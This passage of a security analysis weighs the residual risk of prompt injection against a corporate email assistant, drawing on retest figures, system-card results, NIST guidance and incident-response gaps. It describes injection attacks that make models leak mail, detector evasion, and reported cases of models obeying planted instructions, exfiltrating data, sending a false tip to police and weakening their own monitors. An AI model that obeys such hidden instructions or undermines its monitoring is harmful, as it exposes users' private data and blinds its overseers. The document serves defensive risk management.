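| What the company fixed | A filter screens incoming text. The mail server refuses outside mail that an employee has not approved |
| Evidence | Retest on 18 November with the supplier's release of 1 September. Original messages: 3 successes in 200, down from 46. Adapted messages: 18 in 200. Two testers who had not built the fix, but knew how it worked, spent two days adapting the messages. The testers approved or rejected outgoing mail themselves |
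| What remains | A 1.5% success rate for original messages (95% interval 0.3% to 4.3%) and 9% for adapted ones (5% to 14%). About a 43% chance of at least one leak before expiry. Not tested: instructions in pictures or calendar invitations, attacks spread over several emails, false statements in summaries |
| Who bears it | The company, about $2,000 for a leak. Employees and suppliers whose messages are in the mailbox. The company has told the employees but not the suppliers |
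| Assumptions | 25 attempts with original messages and two with adapted ones before expiry, all independent. Employees read what they approve. The mailbox contains no contracts, passwords or medical details |
| Monitoring | A security analyst reads the log of outside mail every week and counts the messages the filter catches |
| Owner and approver | Owner: head of mail systems. Approver: chief operating officer, as an exception, because adapted attacks exceed the limit of 4 in 200. The finding stays open |
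| Expiry | 26 February 2027. The mail server then blocks outside mail unless the approver renews the statement |
| Reopen if | The model, its instructions, the filter or the permissions change; one leak is confirmed; the filter catches more than 20 malicious messages in a month; the team starts handling more sensitive mail |

The 43% chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.985²⁵ × 0.91². If only the first leak costs anything, the expected loss is about $900. The chance would be about 17% if both true success rates were at the low ends of their intervals, and about 75% if both were at the high ends.

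The approver can defend accepting a 43% chance of a leak because the mailbox contains little that would hurt anyone. A colleague who disagrees can point to the entry they dispute, and might object, for instance, that repair requests reveal which offices have broken locks.

The weakest entry is the assumption that employees read what they approve, because the testers made the approvals themselves. The company could replace this assumption with a measured figure by running a week-long trial with the facilities team, in which the testers slip in a few harmless fake leaks.

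The expiry entry has a safe default. If everyone forgets the statement, the company loses some convenience in February, but the risk doesn't continue without approval.

### What a reader cannot learn from "low"

Many companies would write a shorter statement: "Prompt injection mitigated through filtering and user confirmation. Residual risk: low." This is true for the facilities mailbox, since an expected loss of $900 is low for most companies.

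The head of the merger team might read the short version and ask for the sending function too, without learning that the "low" rating depended on the mailboxes holding routine mail. With the same assistant, fix and success rates, the expected loss for her mailboxes would be $244,000 a year, based on the company's earlier estimate.

If a report rates the residual risk only as "low", an engineer who installs a new model in January can't tell whether the rating still applies. An auditor who learns of a leak in February can't tell whether anybody misjudged the risk, because almost any number of leaks is compatible with "low". With the full statement, she can see that one leak was quite likely and that five would mean something was badly wrong.

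The word also combines likelihood and harm. A 43% chance of losing $2,000 has almost the same expected cost as a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $900,000, but a small company might ignore the first risk and insure against the second.

An executive with 300 risks to review needs a short label, and "low" is acceptable as long as it is the first line of a full statement that she can open.

### Risk registers and federal authorisation papers

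NIST IR 8286, a guide to managing cybersecurity risk alongside an organisation's other risks, includes a sample risk register. In the original 2020 edition, the columns cover the risk's description, category and priority; its likelihood, impact and overall exposure; the response's type, cost and description; and the risk's owner and status. A row for the assistant could show that the head of mail systems owns a risk of moderate likelihood and low impact, and that the company chose to mitigate it.

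The sample row is better than "low" because it separates likelihood from impact and includes an owner. But the sample has no columns for test conditions, assumptions, an approver or an expiry date. The company could add them, though a row containing the whole statement would be unreadable. Linking the row to the statement works better, because the register can then still show many risks side by side.

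NIST's latest draft on enterprise risk, by Witte, builds on such registers and is open for comment until 7 December 2026. NIST says the draft also covers using the register to make decisions about staff. For the assistant, the register could help justify the hours an analyst spends reading the mail log. If the company later cut the analyst's post, the monitoring entry in the statement would no longer be true.

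US federal agencies come closer to a full statement because they record the approver, the expiry date and the reopening events, all of which the sample register lacks. Under SP 800-37, the authorising official receives a package that includes the security and privacy plans, the assessment reports and the plan of action and milestones. The official's written decision sets out any terms and conditions, when the authorisation ends or how often it needs review, and events that may trigger an earlier review.

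The form is weaker on test results. Federal assessors normally judge each part of a control as either "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". A filter that stops 91% of adapted attacks doesn't fit either label well, and a later reader would need to know whether 18 or 180 of 200 attacks succeeded. Assessors can put the figures in their comments, but the form doesn't prompt them to.

An agency may also rely on another agency's authorisation package instead of repeating the whole assessment. This saves a great deal of work, but reuse is risky in the assistant's case because the second agency might apply the conclusion for a facilities mailbox to an investigator's mailbox.

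### System cards as statements of remaining risk

For a company that rents a model from a supplier, the system card may be the most detailed account of remaining risk that the supplier provides. The card supports the supplier's decision to release the model, so it can't cover what a customer connects the model to.

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes two results on indirect prompt injection. In OpenAI's automated tests, the model resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23%. On a set of 1,810 attacks from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers had an 8.5% chance of success within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

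The 8.5% figure is more useful to the company than the more flattering 99.79%, because an attacker can send more than one email. The number of attempts explains only part of the gap. If each attempt independently had a 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time, so Gray Swan's attacks were probably also harder to resist.

The card also has figures on something similar to the company's confirmation step. OpenAI put its models in simulated workplaces with email, messaging and other applications, and gave them ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. It counted harmful outcomes with and without a written policy on when the model should ask the user for approval.

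| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Any harmful outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy prevented more than a third of the data leaks on the older model but none on GPT-6 Astra. The table doesn't include the number of tasks, so the rise from 4.3% to 4.5% may well be chance. Either way, a company that moved to the new model and still credited the policy with a large reduction would be counting a benefit it no longer had. The company also can't substitute these figures for its own retest, because the tasks mostly test the model's judgment in confusing situations, and the policy is an instruction to the model, while the company's control is a rule in the mail server.

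Some relevant information is easy to miss. OpenAI dropped an older injection test called "Connectors" because recent models had almost perfect scores on it. Connectors link a model to outside services, and many assistants use them to reach a mailbox, so the change matters to the company even if the reason for it is sound. Another relevant result is in the alignment chapter, away from the injection results. OpenAI let models find a simulated message board with planted instructions, such as to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of samples and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% is not an estimate for ordinary use.

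Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports zero successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder says this result holds only with Auto Mode, a feature of products such as Claude Cowork that scans incoming data for hidden instructions and blocks dangerous actions before the model carries them out. Without Auto Mode, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time against Opus 5 and only 0.93% of the time against the smaller Sonnet 5.

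A company that builds its own assistant on Opus 5 should start from the 3.7% and can use the two layers of Auto Mode as a guide to what safeguards to add. It might also try Sonnet 5. It still needs an injection figure for a mailbox. In an earlier card, Anthropic reported injection results separately for coding, computer use and browser use, and results can differ greatly between such categories. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a coding environment, although the same model was easy to fool through a graphical interface.

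Gray Swan, an outside tester, provides comparable figures for Gemini 4. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 indicators of risk. Across 15 injection attacks, the chance of a compromise was 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon, 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan says it funds the public assessments itself and controls the conclusions. The figures are enough to rule out Nemotron for reading mail from strangers, but the difference between the two Gemini models is too small to guide a choice between them.

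### Figures that do not carry over

Comparing figures from different cards is less reliable than comparing models within one card. OpenAI's card lists a 27.0% chance that GPT-5.6 Sol is compromised within 15 attempts, while Schneier quoted 20.0% for the same model. The attacks may differ, and OpenAI warns that its comparison values may come from versions of a model later than the one it launched. Readers can therefore reasonably conclude that Opus 5, at 2.0%, resists these attacks better than GPT-6 Astra, at 8.5%, but not that it is exactly four times better.

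A statement that gives the model only as "GPT-6" could also hide a large difference between models with similar names. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injection attacks. If OpenAI used the same test for both models, attacks succeed nearly 14 times as often on GPT-6 Sol as on GPT-6 Astra.

A newer model release can be less resistant to attack than the one before it. The GPT-6.2 card, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports "regressions in jailbreak resistance", after which OpenAI adjusted how the models refuse high-risk requests. Resistance to jailbreaks differs from resistance to hidden instructions, but the example is a good reason to retest before renewing a residual-risk statement.

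When a new model reopens a statement, the company may not need to rewrite all of it. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic presents its argument about the alignment risk of its latest model as changes to a set of numbered claims. The model's greater abilities weakened some of the claims, five stayed the same, and Anthropic judged that its overall conclusion still held. The company could do the same, since a new model would change the evidence and the remaining risk, but probably not the scenario or the people who bear the risk.

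thezvi likes the method but worries that it could keep an argument alive for too long, because each small change is easy to dismiss. Suppose the success rate of adapted attacks rose from 9% to 11%, then 13%, then 15%. An approver who compared each figure only with the previous one might renew the statement every time. Showing the original 9% beside the latest result would help, as would writing the statement from scratch once a year.

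OpenAI's card also has a dated change log, a practice the company could copy with very little effort. In one entry, OpenAI reports that it corrected some health results after finding a mistake in its test setup. A customer who had relied on the old values can see what changed and when.

### NIST's draft documentation templates

Cards would be easier to compare if suppliers documented their models the same way. In July 2026, NIST released a draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) describes it as a set of templates for documenting datasets and models consistently, with guidance on common difficulties and trade-offs. According to CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation*, NIST expects the draft to help organisations with limited resources, which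 could use the templates as a starting point for their own.

The draft is the first from a pilot programme in which NIST collects public input early, revises a preliminary text and then offers it to a standards organisation. Comments closed on 16 September. Any resulting standard will be voluntary, and the standards organisation may change the text considerably.

A common template would help most with risks and limits by requiring suppliers to report each attack success rate with the number of attempts, the safeguards that were on and the exact model version. The Opus 5 result would then always appear as 0% with Auto Mode and 3.7% without it.

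The templates cover datasets and models, so they can't replace the company's own statement. The assistant's remaining risk depends on its permission to send mail, the filter, the approval rule and what is in the mailbox, none of which the model's supplier knows. A completed template would give the company better evidence for its statement, but the company would still have to write the other nine parts.

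### Disclosure without helping attackers

If the company starts selling the assistant to other firms, those firms become downstream deployers, and the company should tell them about the remaining risk. But a full statement would also help an attacker. For example, if the mail server blocks the assistant after three attempts to contact new addresses within a minute, an attacker who knows this will limit it to two attempts a minute.

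Customers need the success rates and the conditions for safe operation, which are mostly of little use to attackers. The exact wording of the 18 messages that worked would be more useful to an attacker, and customers have little need for it. Writers therefore usually prepare separate versions for different readers.

| Information | Internal version | Customer version | Public version |
|---|---|---|---|
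| Messages that worked | Full text | None | None |
| Success rates and test conditions | All | All | Rates, attempts, date and model version |
| Known gaps without a fix | Full description | What to switch off, and the reason in brief | General description |
| Monitoring | Exact thresholds | Settings the customer controls | That monitoring exists |
| Requirements for safe operation | All | All | All |
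| People | Owner and approver | Named contact | Address for reporting flaws |

NIST suggests keeping risk records in a secure repository that the relevant staff can access. The internal version has to be secure because it contains working attacks, but it also has to be accessible because the engineer who repeats the tests needs those attacks.

The hard cases are gaps that customers can act on and attackers can exploit. If the filter doesn't check calendar invitations, customers should disconnect their calendars until it does. One of the 300 customers will probably forward the notice, and an attacker who reads "disconnect calendars" can guess why. The notice then makes customers who follow it safer but puts those who ignore it in more danger than before. If the company can disable the calendar connection for everyone, it should do that before sending the notice.

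Suppliers often delay publishing ordinary software flaws until they have a fix. This worked for EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that, as Cross notes, let hidden instructions extract data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers before the details became public. Residual risk is different because it remains after the supplier has finished fixing a flaw or has decided not to fix it. A supplier that waited for a complete fix for prompt injection might never tell its customers about the risk.

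A company can also use secrecy to avoid embarrassment. To check for this, it can write down what an attacker could do with each piece of information it leaves out. It would struggle to name a use for the rate of 18 in 200, because attackers already know that repeated attempts can work and OpenAI publishes comparable figures. The rate therefore belongs in the customer version, even if the company loses a sale by including it.

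All three versions should have the same date and reference number, so that they are updated together when there is a new test result. Otherwise the public page may still say "strong protection" after the internal figure has doubled. Redacting the internal version is another way to keep the versions consistent, and it lets readers see that something is missing, which they may not be able to tell from a rewritten summary.

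End users need much less detail. For the facilities team, two sentences beside the approval button would do: "Emails can contain hidden text that tricks the assistant into sending private mail. Check the address and open every attachment before you approve." Users wouldn't learn what to check from a general warning that AI can make mistakes.

The suppliers who write to the facilities team are neither deployers nor end users, so Manage 1.4 doesn't clearly cover them. The company could add a line to the team's email signature saying that an AI assistant reads the mailbox, so that a supplier with a confidential quote could phone instead. The line would also alert attackers to the assistant, but they could discover it with a single email, while suppliers have no easy way to find out.

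## Where framework guidance and security work part

When the company turns on the email assistant for the facilities mailbox, it has a mapping, a remediation record and a residual-risk statement, and adapted attacks still succeed in 18 of 200 attempts. That is roughly what critics of the AI RMF would expect. Their argument is short:

1. Defending an AI system takes specific actions that have deadlines and that somebody can check.
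2. The AI RMF consists of general outcomes.
3. An organisation can therefore achieve the outcomes and still run an insecure system.

Defence mostly depends on specific actions, but somebody has to choose them. A rule in the mail server keeps unapproved mail inside the company, while the guidance to "plan and document a response" stops nothing until an engineer turns it into such a rule. Through its mapping, the company found that nobody owned the assistant's permission to send mail. Using a catalogue of controls would not have given that permission an owner.

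The framework is also as general as its critics claim. Huang and colleagues object that it defines no mechanism for turning evidence, such as a configuration file, into a reproducible security result. Two assessors could compare the same test results with Measure 2.7 and reach different verdicts. Some outcomes are easier to check, such as Manage 2.4, where anyone can try the off switch and see whether the assistant stops.

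An organisation can complete a list of specific controls and still be insecure. "Install a prompt injection detector by Friday" is specific, timed and checkable, but Nasr and colleagues got past three such detectors more than 90% of the time. Specific instructions still have an advantage, because an outsider can check whether the organisation followed them and then test whether they helped.

### The case for a general framework

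Defenders of the AI RMF can reply that NIST built it to organise decisions. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes it as independent of sector and use, and calls it credible partly because NIST consulted government, industry and civil society during 18 months of drafting. A rule precise enough for the email assistant would be useless for software that forecasts machine failures. A hospital and a bank can't share a rule about outgoing mail, but both have to decide who owns a risk and how much of it to accept.

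On this view, other documents, such as control overlays and sector catalogues, supply the actions. Some add detail to the framework's subcategories. Under Measure 1.1, which covers choosing what to measure, the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends red teaming and warns against ignoring a risk because it is hard to measure. It also notes that current models are typically vulnerable to prompt injection. The City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan* combines the AI RMF with SP 800-61, NIST's incident-response guide, in a template that other agencies can adapt.

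This is a good defence of NIST's design, but it holds only if the second document exists and organisations use it. The overlay for AI agents is still unfinished almost four years after the framework came out. A company that uses only the AI RMF may have organised its decisions about defences without building any.

### The Guelph audit

In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the gap between compliance and security by auditing three documents line by line: the AI RMF, a risk toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, and ALTAI, an EU self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. They identified 136 security concerns, 78 of them in the AI RMF, and reported that the framework leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed.

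A concern was any recommendation that could compromise security if an organisation followed it as written. Five researchers first read the documents independently and later discarded issues they could not agree on. Their agreement on the NIST text was 0.88 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. Four industry experts then reviewed a sample weighted towards the most serious concerns, and a concern was kept only if at least three of them accepted it.

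Of the 78 concerns, 32 were about processes that NIST had not fully defined and 20 were about ambiguous wording. For example, the auditors objected that NIST does not define "acceptable limits" or give a frequency for "regular tracking". The rest concerned sensitive data or controls that nobody could enforce.

The researchers rated each concern's probability from 1 to 5 and its severity from 1 to 4, and used the two ratings to sort the concerns into four levels of risk. They then calculated:

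compliance-security gap = (concerns rated high or extremely high / all concerns) × 100

"Unaddressed" is a misleading name for this result because the formula does not account for whether another part of the framework deals with the concern. The total is also the number of faults the auditors found in the text, not the number of risks AI systems face. Finding another 78 trivial faults would have halved the percentage, even though the framework would have looked worse.

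The published percentages don't match the paper's own counts either:

| Document | Concerns | Rated high or extremely high | Share calculated from the counts | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | 78 | 49 | 63% | 69%, but 56% in the discussion |
| UK toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63% | 80% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 61% | 75% |

Based on the counts, the three documents are practically tied.

Two of the paper's other measures have a deeper problem because neither reflects a document's total risk. The "root cause vulnerability score" is each cause's share of the total risk. Those shares add up to 1, so their average is always 1 divided by the number of causes, which is why the paper reports 0.25 for the two documents with four causes and 0.33 for ALTAI, which has three. The "attack vector potential index" multiplies each cause's share of the concerns by its share of the risk and adds the results.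 A document with a single trivial concern would score 1, the worst possible result, while one with 400 equally serious concerns spread evenly over four causes would score 0.25. ALTAI has the highest score, 0.51, mainly because 19 of its 28 concerns have the same cause.

The paper illustrates its concerns about the NIST framework with real incidents, including the Anthem breach of 2015 and the Cloudflare leak of 2017. Both happened before the AI RMF existed, so they aren't evidence that following it left anyone exposed. The paper's comparison table also lists the Playbook as the NIST text. If the auditors worked from the Playbook, they were partly criticising it for not being mandatory, although it only offers voluntary suggestions.

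Madhavan and colleagues criticise organisations that treat the three documents as security guides, and that criticism is fair. They say they are not accusing the documents of failing at their original purposes. It would be unfair to judge an outcome framework by how many enforceable controls it contains, since any such framework would fail. The list of vague phrases is probably the most useful part of the audit, because a company can write its own definition beside each one. For the email assistant, "acceptable limits" became 4 successes in 200 attempts, and "regular tracking" became reading the mail log weekly.

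### Permission to deploy

Saparning (2026) raises a different objection in *AI Deployment Authorisation*. He argues that an organisation can comply fully with the AI RMF and still not know whether its system is safe enough for a hospital or a power grid. NIST provides no thresholds or decision rules, so following the framework produces a description of risks and plans rather than a licence to deploy. Aircraft, by contrast, need a certificate of airworthiness before they fly.

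The framework does cover the decision whether to deploy, in Manage 1.1 and in its limit on unacceptable risks. Wasil and colleagues also cite that limit, but argue that the framework should not substitute for binding regulation. Saparning's objection is better put as a complaint that the organisation that wants to deploy the system makes this decision itself, without needing any outsider to agree.

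He proposes scoring each deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals and rules, effects on third parties, human control, and auditability. A regulator would set the thresholds for each use, and a system would fail if any score missed its threshold, so excellent logs could not make up for an assistant that forwards private mail in 9% of attacks. A system that passed would receive a time-limited digital certificate, which the regulator could revoke after a serious incident.

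The risk formula in Saparning needs a correction. Saparning defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm, but approves systems with high scores. Unless a higher score means less risk, more dangerous systems would pass more easily.

Choosing the thresholds is harder. A regulator who demanded 70 out of 100 for human control would have to explain why 65 was too low. The comparison with aviation is also incomplete, because regulators require airlines to identify hazards and manage risks as well as to hold certificates. Outside approval makes sense for AI that triages patients, but requiring it for every office assistant would cause long delays, and the supplier might replace the model before the company received approval.

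Under NIST's newer guidance, the organisation still decides for itself whether to go ahead with an AI agent. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten voluntary practices that NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published on 16 October 2026. One is to assess the risks before training, evaluating or deploying an agent, and to start only when leadership is satisfied.

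### Speed

The AI RMF calls for regular testing and monitoring but doesn't say how often, so an organisation that reviews its assistant once a year can call that regular. OpenAI published three system cards in eleven weeks, which is less than a quarter of the time between such reviews.

Attackers can be much faster. Mondaq's *Frontier AI Models And Cybersecurity Readiness* cites a study of more than 750 major incidents by the security group Unit 42, in which the fastest attackers went from first access to stealing data in 72 minutes. These are extremes, and security companies have an interest in publicising them, but a company can't assume that its attacker will be slow.

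An analyst reads the assistant's mail log once a week, so a leak that begins just after she finishes can continue for seven days, 140 times as long as those 72 minutes. Reading the log daily would still leave a gap of one day, 20 times as long as the 72 minutes. Only an automatic rule, such as the mail server's block on rapid attempts to contact new addresses, can act in time. The weekly reading remains useful for spotting leaks too slow to trigger the rule.

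The critics are right about this gap. A plan with a weekly log and a plan with an automatic block could both meet Manage 4.1, even though far more mail could leave the company under the first. But some work doesn't need to be fast. An executive can reconsider the company's risk tolerance once a year, as long as the safeguards can operate without her decision.

### Monitoring after deployment

NIST included monitoring in the AI RMF in 2023, but in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), its own staff reported that monitoring methods were still immature. They drew on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 200 participants from government, industry and universities, and found broad agreement that monitoring is necessary but no trusted standards for how to do it.

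Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor, or what to do once an anomaly appeared. They asked who was responsible for fixing incidents, how often to re-evaluate a system, and whether "continuous" really means continuous. Several of the obstacles they described would affect the email assistant:

- Suppliers add features faster than customers can arrange to monitor them.
- Records of one event may be scattered across several systems.
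- Careful monitoring is expensive, especially if people have to review the results.
- Companies have little incentive to report what they find.

Monitoring can also create a privacy risk. An analyst who reads every outgoing message sees the private mail that the company is trying to protect. The company could record just addresses, times and attachment sizes, and let her open a message only after an alert. She might then miss a leak to an address that closely resembles a supplier's.

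The remarks come from people who chose to attend or were invited by NIST, so they don't show how common each problem is. Rao and colleagues also did not test any monitoring methods. Even so, the report weakens the defence that organisations only need to look elsewhere for the details, because many of the details of monitoring are still unsettled.

The company can still answer most of the participants' questions for one assistant. It named an analyst, chose a log and listed the events after which it must reopen its statement. This is far easier to do for one assistant than for 200 AI tools, each with its own supplier and records.

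### Incident response

NIST IR 8621, the report on a workshop that NIST held in May 2026, deals with what happens after monitoring reveals an attack. MeriTalk quotes its warning that response procedures built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* lists the difficulties participants identified, which this table applies to the assistant:

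| Task | What existing practice lacks | For the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Ordinary monitoring may miss prompt injection and unauthorised agent actions | The mail server records an authorised account sending a normal email |
| Containment | Isolating one machine may not stop an agent with access to several services | Blocking its mail leaves it connected to calendars and shared files |
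| Investigation | The same input can produce different outputs | The malicious message may do nothing when an investigator tries it again |
| Help from suppliers | Suppliers may control the records and the means of repair | The company may have no contractual right to the model supplier's logs |

If a message works 9% of the time, ten independent replays will all fail 39% of the time (0.91¹⁰). An investigator who saw ten failures could wrongly conclude that the message was harmless.

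Two speakers at the workshop argued for building on existing incident response practices, according to the abstracts in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026). Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity thinks the usual stages of incident response still apply, but that each has a weak point when the system is an agent. For instance, investigators need a record of the system's exact conditions from before the incident. Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services says AI incidents fit the same planning cycle, with new assets and failures. He recommends finding the necessary logs and writing containment plans in advance.

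For the assistant, that means storing the model version, instructions and filter settings with each outgoing message. It also means preparing a single command that revokes all the assistant's permissions, including its access to shared files. Manage 4.1 doesn't mention either measure, so the company has to work them out itself.

NIST (2025) last revised SP 800-61 to fit the Cybersecurity Framework. It now plans a part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse and malfunction. MeriTalk reports that the plan has no deadlines. In the meantime, companies can use the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026), an industry guide that covers the stages from preparation to post-incident work.

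The ten practices of October 2026 are less suitable for the assistant. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents, and their definition of "control incident" covers only actions that nobody instructed. The National Law Review explains that prompt injection falls outside this definition because an agent that obeys a hidden message is following an attacker's instructions. The distinction helps to identify the cause, but the company may not know it during the first hour and should cut off the assistant in either case.

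In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga similarly complains that the document offers little to outsiders harmed by an agent. Anthropic said that one of its models sent Philadelphia police a false tip that went undetected for 72 days. The executive recommends relying on logs kept by the system that receives an agent's actions, because agents have sometimes weakened their own monitors. The company's use of the mail server's log fits that advice.

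### The Drift compromise

In August 2025, attackers used stolen access tokens from Drift, an AI chat assistant, to copy data from hundreds of companies. Drift, made by the software company Salesloft, answers questions from website visitors and books sales meetings. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records, and the tokens let Drift log in without a password. According to Google's security researchers, the attackers exported Salesforce records between 8 and 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August.

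The attackers did not have to trick the model behind Drift. For a company that had installed the assistant, the relevant outcomes would have been these:

| Outcome | What the customer could have done | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Map 4.2 (component controls) | Document the token, what it could read and where it would work | Prevention, if the customer then restricted it |
| Measure 2.7 (security test) | Test how much data someone with the token could export | Prevention, if the result led to a fix |
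| Manage 3.1 (third parties) | Follow Salesloft's security notices | Little, because the main thefts ended before Salesloft revoked the tokens |
| Manage 4.1 (monitoring) | Set an alarm for unusually large exports | A shorter theft |
| Manage 2.4 (switching off) | Prepare to revoke the token immediately | A shorter theft, but only after an alarm |
| Govern 6.2 (third-party incidents) | Plan how to replace any passwords in the stolen records | Less harm afterwards |

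Okta, a company that sells login security, reported that attackers tried to use a stolen token against it and failed because its Salesforce account accepted connections only from approved network addresses. The AI RMF does not mention this setting. A customer might have found it while working on Map 4.2, but another could have written "Salesloft manages the token" in its own Map 4.2 document and lost its data.

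In this case, several of the framework's outcomes would have directed a careful customer to the weak point, but only a specific setting would have closed it. Most of the necessary safeguards were ordinary account security, which companies needed long before they had AI, and a company that read only AI guidance could easily overlook them. Recent attacks typically involve gaps in this kind of security. Mondaq reports that weaknesses in accounts and credentials played a material role in nearly 90% of Unit 42's investigations.

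### What state laws reward

Some US states have given companies a legal reason to follow NIST's guidance. Colorado's original AI Act recognised the AI RMF as a basis for an affirmative defence, which a defendant has to prove. But Colorado repealed and replaced the act in 2026 (Dhiman, 2026, *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*). Companies that adopted the framework to qualify for the original defence can no longer rely on that defence.

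The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, gives a company a defence only if it discovered the violation itself. The company can do so through feedback or testing, including red teaming. It can also rely on an internal review if it substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. People often summarise the Act as protecting companies that follow NIST's framework, which omits the requirement that the company discover the violation.

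This is better than rewarding paperwork alone, because a company that has policies but first learns of a violation from the state's attorney general has not discovered it itself. The act also gives companies a reason to test. Without some protection, a lawyer might advise a company not to run a test, for fear that a record of 18 successful attacks in 200 attempts would become evidence in a lawsuit.

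The requirement to comply "substantially" with the profile is more likely to encourage paperwork. Dhiman counts more than two hundred suggested actions in the profile, and a court would have to decide whether 80 were enough. A cautious company might write a paragraph on each action, including those irrelevant to its systems.

The effect on the email assistant would be small. The Texas act is mainly about deliberate abuses, such as building AI to encourage people to harm themselves, so an accidental leak of private mail would probably not violate it. The company would still face data breach and privacy laws. To encourage better security, a legislature could make the defence depend on evidence that a company fixed the flaws it found and tested the fixes.

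### Evidence on adoption and outcomes

Dhiman reports that US agencies and government buyers increasingly treat the AI RMF as an expected baseline. This is evidence that the framework is influential, but it doesn't show how many organisations use it thoroughly or whether those that do suffer fewer successful attacks. No public study appears to have made that comparison.

Surveys of breaches offer the closest evidence. In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025), 13% of the organisations studied reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. The 97% figure is consistent with the Drift case, but it would mean little if almost all organisations lacked such controls. It also covers only access controls, so it cannot show whether adopting a framework leads companies to install them.

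Comparing companies that adopt the AI RMF with those that don't would be difficult. Adopters may be richer and employ more security staff, and "adoption" can mean anything from a signed policy to months of testing. Better monitoring can also make a company look worse. If adopters suffered 60 incidents and detected 80% of them, while a similar group of other companies suffered 100 and detected 40%, the adopters would report 48 incidents and the others 40.

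Incident databases don't solve this yet. In his abstract for NIST's workshop, Sean McGregor of the AI Incident Database notes that isolated incidents reveal little about how likely they are to recur. Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University adds that the records often rely on second-hand accounts and omit information about the systems involved.

A large organisation could test this more directly by giving 40 teams with similar AI assistants the same number of hours to improve security. Half of the teams, chosen at random, would map their findings to the AI RMF before fixing anything, and the rest would start on the fixes immediately. Outside testers who did not know which teams had done the mapping would then attack all 40 assistants and repeat the attacks six months later, after the models had changed.
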